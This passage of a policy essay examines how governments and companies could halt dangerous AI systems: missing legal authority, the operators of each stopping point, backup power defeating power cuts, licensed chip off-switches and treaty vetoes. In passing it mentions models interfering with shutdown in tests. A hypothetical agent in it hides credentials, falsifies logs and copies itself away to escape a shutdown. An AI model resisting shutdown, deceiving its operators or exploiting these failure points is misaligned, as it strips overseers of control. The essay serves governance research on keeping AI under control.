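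The finding that legal authority was missing in 506 of 632 cases depends on a coding rule. Perez told the models to classify harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, because victims mainly lacked a right to have the material removed. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Leaving those cases out would reduce the legal share from 80 to 67 percent, and counting them as technical gaps would reduce it to 41 percent. Perez's check reclassified only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, and gave 68 percent. The rule could not have produced the opposite result for autonomous systems, because it only adds cases to the legal category.

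The database collects things that went wrong, and an operator who stops a system before it hurts anyone seldom makes the news. The 80 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that four out of five attempts to stop an AI system fail.

### Few laws reach a running system

Perez's survey of forty laws, standards and company policies helps explain why this authority is missing. Seven of the forty contain binding stopping requirements: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a running system.

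Of the Vietnamese, Korean and EU laws, Vietnam's, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can require them to do so. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life, and the recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the law does not make any agency responsible for acting first. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button but gives no public authority the power to press it.

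The other four cover a service or its use. For instance, Chinese regulators can suspend a chatbot service whose provider refuses to correct violations. California's law includes a binding stop that is unrelated to dangerous models. It requires a company to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

### Six stopping points and their owners

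A powerful system runs on many machines at once, so, as Axios points out, no single switch can turn it off. Feldgoise and colleagues divide interventions into levels, from chips and buildings up to software and communications. At each level the intervention owner, the party with technical control, can act narrowly or broadly, for example by disconnecting one chip or a whole data center, or by blocking one internet address or many. The owners named below come mainly from Perez and from Colgan and colleagues, whose white paper on cutting the power to AI ranks the possible responses as a ladder.

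| Stopping point | Intervention owner | How a stop there can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, such as email or payment software | The company using the agent | The agent's program tries another tool |
| Accounts and passwords | The developer, the company using the agent or the cloud provider | The agent has credentials nobody knows about |
| Model service | The developer or whoever hosts the model | Instructions already sent are still carried out, or copies run elsewhere |
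| Networks | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data center | One connection is missed |
| Data centers | The operator, or the utility that supplies the power | The operator refuses or cannot be reached, or backup power takes over |
| Chips | The data center today, and perhaps a chip maker or regulator in future | Most chips have no built-in control |

Some models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests, so Perez wants both the controls and the means of checking that an order is genuine kept out of the agent's reach.

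### The veto nobody intended

When an agent runs on several companies' machines, shutting it down requires all of them to act, so each company has a veto, even though nobody chose this arrangement. If copies run at three cloud companies, for example, any one of them can keep the agent running by refusing, hesitating or not answering the phone.

Suppose an agent runs at *c* sites, *s* owners at each site could stop it there, and each owner independently acts in time with probability *q*. The chance of stopping it everywhere is

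(1 − (1 − *q*)ˢ)ᶜ.

If each site has one owner with a 90 percent chance of acting, the order has a 73 percent chance of succeeding at all three sites, or 53 percent if there are six. Adding a second owner at each of the three sites, such as a data center operator who can act if the cloud company does not, raises the chance to 97 percent. The gain would be smaller if both owners were waiting for the same evidence or the same lawyer's advice.

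In 2008, a malicious program called the Conficker worm began spreading. Antivirus firms, internet service providers and the organizations that register web addresses formed a voluntary group to contain it. Perez quotes one participant as recalling that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The companies did cooperate, but most had little to lose by fighting a worm, whereas a cloud company asked to cut off a paying customer may fear a lawsuit.

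Existing law can move the duty to act away from the party best able to act. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider. The original developer may still run the underlying model, but it only has to give the new provider information and technical help, mainly for certifying the system.

Perez proposes requiring whoever controls each point where a system could be stopped to maintain a way to stop it there. The AI Kill Switch Act would place that duty only on the companies it covers. He would also let a public agency give emergency orders to cloud providers, model hosts and operators of the gateways that connect agents to their tools. Before an agent was deployed, everyone whose help would be needed to stop it would have to agree to a binding plan. The plan would remove much of the signing companies' power to block a stop, but a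 company outside the plan could still block the stopping of a copy that had reached it.

### Cutting the electricity

Cutting the power seems to avoid this problem, because a machine can't run any software without electricity. Colgan and colleagues examined whether US officials could cut the power if an AI system escaped control tomorrow, and concluded that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

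They concentrate on moderately dangerous systems that run on identifiable machines but that their developers cannot switch off. Developers or their customers can deal with minor faults, and officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if a system threatened civilization.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. It runs the resulting agent in a data center that rents space to many customers. The license lets the developer restrict what the firm builds and sells, but the developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines running it. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list to cancel, and it sends the firm false logs that show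 nothing wrong.

Officials would next ask the data center to switch off the machines. If the operator refused, they would have to go to court, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route. Federal judges can issue temporary orders quickly, sometimes before hearing the other side. In April 2011 the US government used one to take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and sent the malicious program a command to stop running. But investigators had already found those servers, whereas in this scenario the false logs would delay the search. It is also uncertain what law a judge could apply to a data center that had not broken any. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) adds that the agent might copy itself elsewhere while officials waited for the order.

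Cutting all of the data center's network connections would require many private companies to act, under legal powers that Colgan and colleagues call ill-suited, untested or both. That leaves the electricity supply, where an order faces several obstacles:

- **Finding the agent.** Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so it can run at many more sites, and these are smaller and less visible.
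- **Legal uncertainty.** The rules for the grid do not anticipate that officials might urgently need to disconnect a customer because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. The Energy Department's main emergency power is for keeping electricity flowing. A 2025 Texas law does require large new data centers to have equipment for remote disconnection, but for use when the grid is short of power.
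- **Backup power.** Data centers have batteries and generators so that they can keep running when the grid fails.
- **Escape.** An agent that can move to other machines, perhaps abroad, faster than officials can find it and issue an order will survive the power cut.

Colgan and colleagues point to two recent outages in Virginia in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. In July 2024 a transmission line failed, and data centers that had been using about 1.5 gigawatts switched to their own power. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* reports that a year later, a fire at a substation in Loudoun County left data centers on backup power for several days.

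Backup power also lets an operator keep blocking a shutdown after the utility has disconnected the building, because the operator who refused to turn off the machines is normally the one who has to turn off the generators. A blackout would also affect every other customer in the building, while the operator could cut power to the suspect machines alone. Congress would therefore gain more from authority to give orders to data center operators, including orders to turn off their generators, than from authority over utilities. Police could enforce such an order only if they knew the data center's address, and no order to an operator or a utility would stop an AI agent that had already moved to computers elsewhere.

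### Off-switches built into chips

Nobody would have to find a chip before shutting it down if the chip stopped whenever its permission to run was not renewed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each AI chip. Each circuit controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data.

When the chip powers on, each circuit has an allowance of zero and blocks its function. The circuit generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to an authorizer. The authorizer uses a secret key to sign a license valid only for that number. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks its function again. A thief could not reuse an old license, because the next request would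 contain a different number.

An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts of the chip that those circuits control. Petrie estimates that each circuit needs at most 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

The design reverses the veto, because the chips stop if nobody acts, though not immediately. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't disable legitimate users, and a chip could keep working until it had used up its allowance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared stolen credentials within half an hour, so this would be too slow to stop agents like them. Shorter licenses would stop a dangerous system sooner, but they would also cause more shutdowns during ordinary outages.

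The hardware is also years away. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated controls of this kind at low readiness, meaning that not even working prototypes existed. Chip makers would need years to design and produce the new chips, and data centers would need longer to replace the old ones. An earlier Petrie paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), proposed a quicker version using firmware, the basic software built into a chip. Petrie thought some existing chips could support it within a year, but it would be easier to defeat by physical tampering.

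### Who would hold the keys

Petrie leaves open who would decide on renewals, suggesting national regulators or a group of countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes licensing as a "pause button" for governments or international bodies. If one office controlled renewals, it could stop every licensed chip in the world simply by not renewing the licenses. It could also renew its allies' licenses and let all others lapse, which is the selective shutdown that would help a small group seize power.

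Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licenses, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign each license.

If the chips' license needs signatures from *k* of *n* holders, any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can stop the chips by refusing to sign.

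| Signatures needed from five holders | Refusals that stop the chips |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |

If four of the five holders must sign, any two can stop a model by withholding their signatures, and four must agree to restart it. That arrangement suited the reversible halt discussed earlier. But here the license covers the chip and not what runs on it, so two hostile holders could shut down hospitals and scientific laboratories along with a dangerous agent. Requiring all five signatures would let any one government switch off the others' computers.

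*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version, in which chips run at reduced capacity when a license expires. Petrie suggests that later designs could license particular models, so that officials could stop one and leave the rest running. That would reduce the harm of a justified halt, but it would also let the license holders decide which models anyone could run. Barnett and colleagues, who favor building the capacity for a halt, acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI. Chip licensing would be less suited to an emergency order from one official than to a long halt agreed by many countries, perhaps alongside chip tracking under a treaty.

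### Hospitals, utilities and firms that depend on the model

Perez compares stopping an AI system to stopping a chemical plant, where cutting the power without first bringing down heat and pressure can cause the accident the operator wanted to prevent. He imagines an agent that controls a country's electricity supply and diverts so much of it to its own computing that the desalination plants fail. Stopping the agent would not immediately restore the water supply, because the plants would take days to recover.

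A shutdown would also disrupt organizations that use AI for everyday work. If a hospital uses a model to sort emergency patients by urgency, nurses would have to do this themselves, perhaps for the first time in years. A bank might be unable to screen payments for fraud and have to either block them or let them through unchecked. A small firm might be unable to serve its customers.

Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, enough to sort patients, authorize payments or keep water flowing. Regulators in each sector would set that minimum. American rules already require many of these institutions to plan for emergencies, but he finds none requiring them to be able to deliver their services without AI.

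Switching to another company's model would often be the cheapest fallback, and it would have worked in June 2026, when only Anthropic's two models were offline. It would fail if the replacement product ran on the same underlying model, or if officials halted several developers' models at once. Hospitals and utilities therefore also need a way to work without AI, and staff who have practiced it.

Good fallbacks would also make a halt easier to justify. Suppose that keeping a safe model off does one-ninth as much harm as letting a dangerous one run. Officials should then order a halt when the probability of danger exceeds 10 percent, by the earlier formula *C* / (*C* + *D*). If fallbacks prevent nine-tenths of the harm from a halt, that threshold drops to about 1 percent. But the institutions would pay for most of the preparation, and many would put it off unless the law required it or the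 government shared the cost.

Some stops will still come too late, so Perez would also limit the irreversible actions an agent can take. A bank could briefly hold large transfers, and a company could keep deleted files recoverable and store copies of essential records offline. Equipment under an agent's control, such as a connected oven, would have a manual stop that anyone present could use without a password. The agency that orders halts would also need a fallback plan so it could keep working after switching off a model its own staff relied on.

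## International agreements and the veto of states

A government that can halt AI models at home has no authority over developers abroad. Lutnick's June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off users in every country without giving any foreign government a say, but it did not affect Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7.

A long halt in one country would also let its rivals catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if American developers stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, a developer in a third country might need a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it soon. Their draft treaty would stop progress toward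 it everywhere, possibly for decades.

### The draft agreement

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. The council could take positive decisions only by consensus. A technical body beneath it would track AI chips, monitor training and propose changes to the rules. The other countries in the coalition would have no vote on the council, though the council could invite some of them to its discussions.

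The technical body's head, the Director-General, would serve a four-year term, renewable once. Appointing or recalling a Director-General would take consensus, so neither power could dismiss one alone, but either could block a successor. The United States used a similar veto at the World Trade Organization, where it blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the appeals body had too few judges to hear cases.

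The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. A laboratory planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ must show the technical body its code and data, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.

The draft agreement would give countries 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspection. Companies could keep using the models they already had, so the agreement would do little to stop an AI agent that had already escaped. But officials would know where most of the world's AI chips were.

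The limit on training would also have to keep falling if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²³ in about two years. The draft restricts research for this reason, but if research continues despite the restrictions and the council cannot agree on a lower limit, laboratories could legally train increasingly dangerous models.

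### When one power objects

Suppose a Chinese laboratory starts a training run of 5 × 10²³ operations with both countries' approval. Two weeks later, the technical body learns from another run that models trained at this scale can carry out serious cyberattacks. The Director-General uses an emergency power to lower the limit to 10²³ immediately. The laboratory has to stop, and China objects.

The emergency limit lasts 30 days. The draft also gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, but doesn't specify whether China could use it within the 30 days. If it could, the emergency power would be of little use. On day 30, the new limit needs both countries' approval. If China refuses, the old limit returns, and the laboratory can argue that its run is legal again. The technical body may order a run to pause when monitoring finds worrying capabilities, but China could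 veto that order too.

The United States has more control over the next run, because no laboratory in the coalition can start another run of that size without written approval from American inspectors. But the draft has no provision for withdrawing an approval after training begins, so the United States cannot end the dangerous run already under way. China would be in the same position if an American laboratory were doing the training.

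China could retaliate by refusing to approve American training runs. The power to block each other's runs gives both governments a reason to compromise, but it also lets either one stall the other's industry over an unrelated dispute.

### A veto over starting and a veto over stopping

A veto preserves whatever is already happening. The more cautious state can use it to prevent a dangerous AI run from starting, but once such a run is under way, another state can use its veto to block a shutdown.

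| Decision | If one power objects | Error this favors |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | The run does not begin | Keeping safe work off |
| Raise the limit on training | The old limit stays | Keeping safe work off |
| Let a paused run resume | The run stays paused | Keeping safe work off |
| Pause a run already under way | The run continues | Letting dangerous work run |
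| Keep an emergency limit past day 30 | The old limit returns | Letting dangerous work run |
| Carry out a challenge inspection | No inspection takes place | Letting dangerous work run |

A challenge inspection is one that a country demands at short notice because it suspects cheating. The council has to approve these, apparently by consensus, so a suspected country with a seat on the council could block its own inspection. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop them. The draft partly compensates by letting the United States and China keep watching each other with satellites and other intelligence.

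Each new state admitted to the council could veto a pause, so adding members would make it harder to stop a run. It would also make it harder to start one, but only if the new members' inspectors also had to approve the run.

### The Security Council's record

The United Nations Security Council works under a similar rule. A decision needs nine votes from its 15 members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. On February 25, 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion, although 11 members had voted for the resolution. In June 2025 the United States vetoed a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza that all 14 other members supported. A state powerful enough to hold a veto will often be a party to the dispute, as it would be in a dispute over its own AI laboratories.

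A veto's effect on an existing measure depends on whether the measure expires. In March 2024 Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the panel of experts that investigated breaches of the UN sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions themselves have no end date, so they remain in force, and the United States could veto any attempt to lift them.

The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran expected that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so they arranged for the old ones to return by default. If any country in the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

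The AI treaty could treat an emergency limit the same way, keeping it in force after day 30 unless both powers voted to end it. The Director-General would have to start the limit, so a hostile government could not impose one alone, but one power's support would be enough to continue it. To stop that power from keeping a mistaken limit forever, the treaty could require the Director-General to present new evidence every few months or let the limit lapse.

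Great powers might reject a rule that allows them to be overruled. Scher and colleagues include the vetoes because no agreement would work without both countries. Even a well-designed default cannot force a state to comply. Russia and China, for example, declared the 2025 snapback invalid and refused to recognize the restored sanctions.

### Inspectors who find and governments that decide

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, separates technical findings from political decisions. Its inspectors and Director General report their findings. A board of 35 countries then decides by majority vote, with no vetoes, whether a state has broken its obligations. The board can report the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

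The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can find a state in breach by majority vote, but any permanent member of the Security Council can veto the Council's response. In September 2005 the board found Iran in breach by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions, and the Security Council imposed sanctions the following year. In 2011 the board found that Syria had secretly built a reactor and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

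Governments can also disregard inspectors' findings. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later and found no such program. Because the report was public, everyone could see afterwards that the inspectors had been right.

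Scher and colleagues say their Executive Council emulates the IAEA's board, but the resemblance is loose because no member of that board has a veto. Their draft also allows a veto over any decision of the technical body, and a government might argue that this includes a finding that its laboratory was breaking the rules. The treaty should exempt findings from the veto and require the technical body to publish at least a summary of them. Governments would probably dispute findings about AI more often than findings about uranium, because inspectors can weigh and sample uranium but have no equally reliable test for whether a model is dangerous.

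### Who would hold a global off switch

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out a research agenda of about 400 questions on how governments could gain the ability to stop AI development. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to monitor dangerous AI and halt it on demand. Chip controls would be one part of it. They want countries to build the switch together before agreeing to use it, because people who doubt that a halt is necessary might still want the option.

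The researchers compare this with three other futures. In a US National Project, the US government would race to build advanced AI and seek control over its development worldwide. Under a light touch, companies would continue much as they do now. In the third, countries would slow one another down by threatening sabotage. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments of four risks, including "lock-in", a harmful order that becomes permanent, such as a global dictatorship.

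| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Even the favored scenario gets only a medium rating for lock-in. The agencies that enforce a halt would know where the chips are, what they are running and who is doing the research. A government that captured those agencies could shut down its rivals and continue its own AI work in secret. The National Project, in which one country controls AI everywhere, is rated worse, partly because of who holds control and partly because the project would be racing to build the dangerous technology itself.

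Scher and colleagues concede that tracking researchers and concentrating chips could serve an authoritarian government. They reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest shared international control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. Shared control is the most useful of the three against a single ambitious government. It would not protect smaller countries if the United States and China agreed to keep advanced AI for themselves, so some of those countries should have inspectors and access to the evidence.

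### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also stop one another's projects without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicted that if one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers if those failed. Expecting this, no country would try. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

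Any single state with good enough hackers or missiles could force an AI shutdown without legal authority, on evidence that nobody else had seen. No court would review the decision, and a government that bombed the wrong building could not undo the damage.

The arrangement does have the advantage that a state could attack without anyone's consent, whereas a great power could veto a pause under the draft treaty. Fear of attack might also persuade governments to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to tell each other in advance what would provoke sabotage, and to build data centers away from cities.

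Barnett and Scher doubt that the threat would stay stable. Countries have to be able to see each other's projects and interfere with them, so security must be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. Projects are hard to hide now because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, but that could change. A country that could no longer see its rival's project might attack on suspicion, or fail to attack when it needed to.

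Sabotage may also only delay a determined government. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

### The employees' statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 names the next day and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies. By August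 2, it had 1,324 names, according to Willison (2026).

Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that the signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if necessary. That is easier to support than a slowdown now, but it leaves open who would decide when a slowdown is necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that companies wanted the government involved because any laboratory that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

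OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that decisions about the pace of AI development "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and should be made through democratic processes. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability, and suggests that domestic regulation might come before an international agreement. A domestic law would at least specify who makes these decisions.

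### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei (2026) proposed a fuller plan on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that slowing down for a year or two would let researchers make models much safer.

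In the first step, every frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, including the coordinated checkpoints mentioned earlier. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, gives a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an example of a possible starting point.

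Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Its evaluators may publish findings without the company's editorial control, so management cannot veto a warning. But the commitment does not let them stop a model. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering.

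The second step would have competitors agree on how fast to improve their products, and antitrust law often forbids such agreements. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Even if the request is sincere, a broad exemption would let today's leading companies set limits that suited them and kept newcomers out. Officials could avoid most of this problem by setting the limits themselves and letting the companies share only safety evidence.

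### What has followed

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord thus lets the companies decide how fast to proceed, which is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI's blueprint recommends.

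By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then proposed a law that would also bind companies that had not volunteered. It would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments and audits, pace frontier development, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although his company had called in June for a coordinated agreement to pause temporarily or at least slow down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

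Governments have made less progress on the third step. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping and Trump reached no formal AI agreement when Xi visited Washington in late September. They did agree to hold a dialogue on AI, with a round planned for November, and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

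Such a channel could save time. After the July attack, Hugging Face and OpenAI took four days to realize they were investigating the same agents, and two governments that distrust each other might take much longer. But the reported terms do not oblige either country to stop a model when the other calls.
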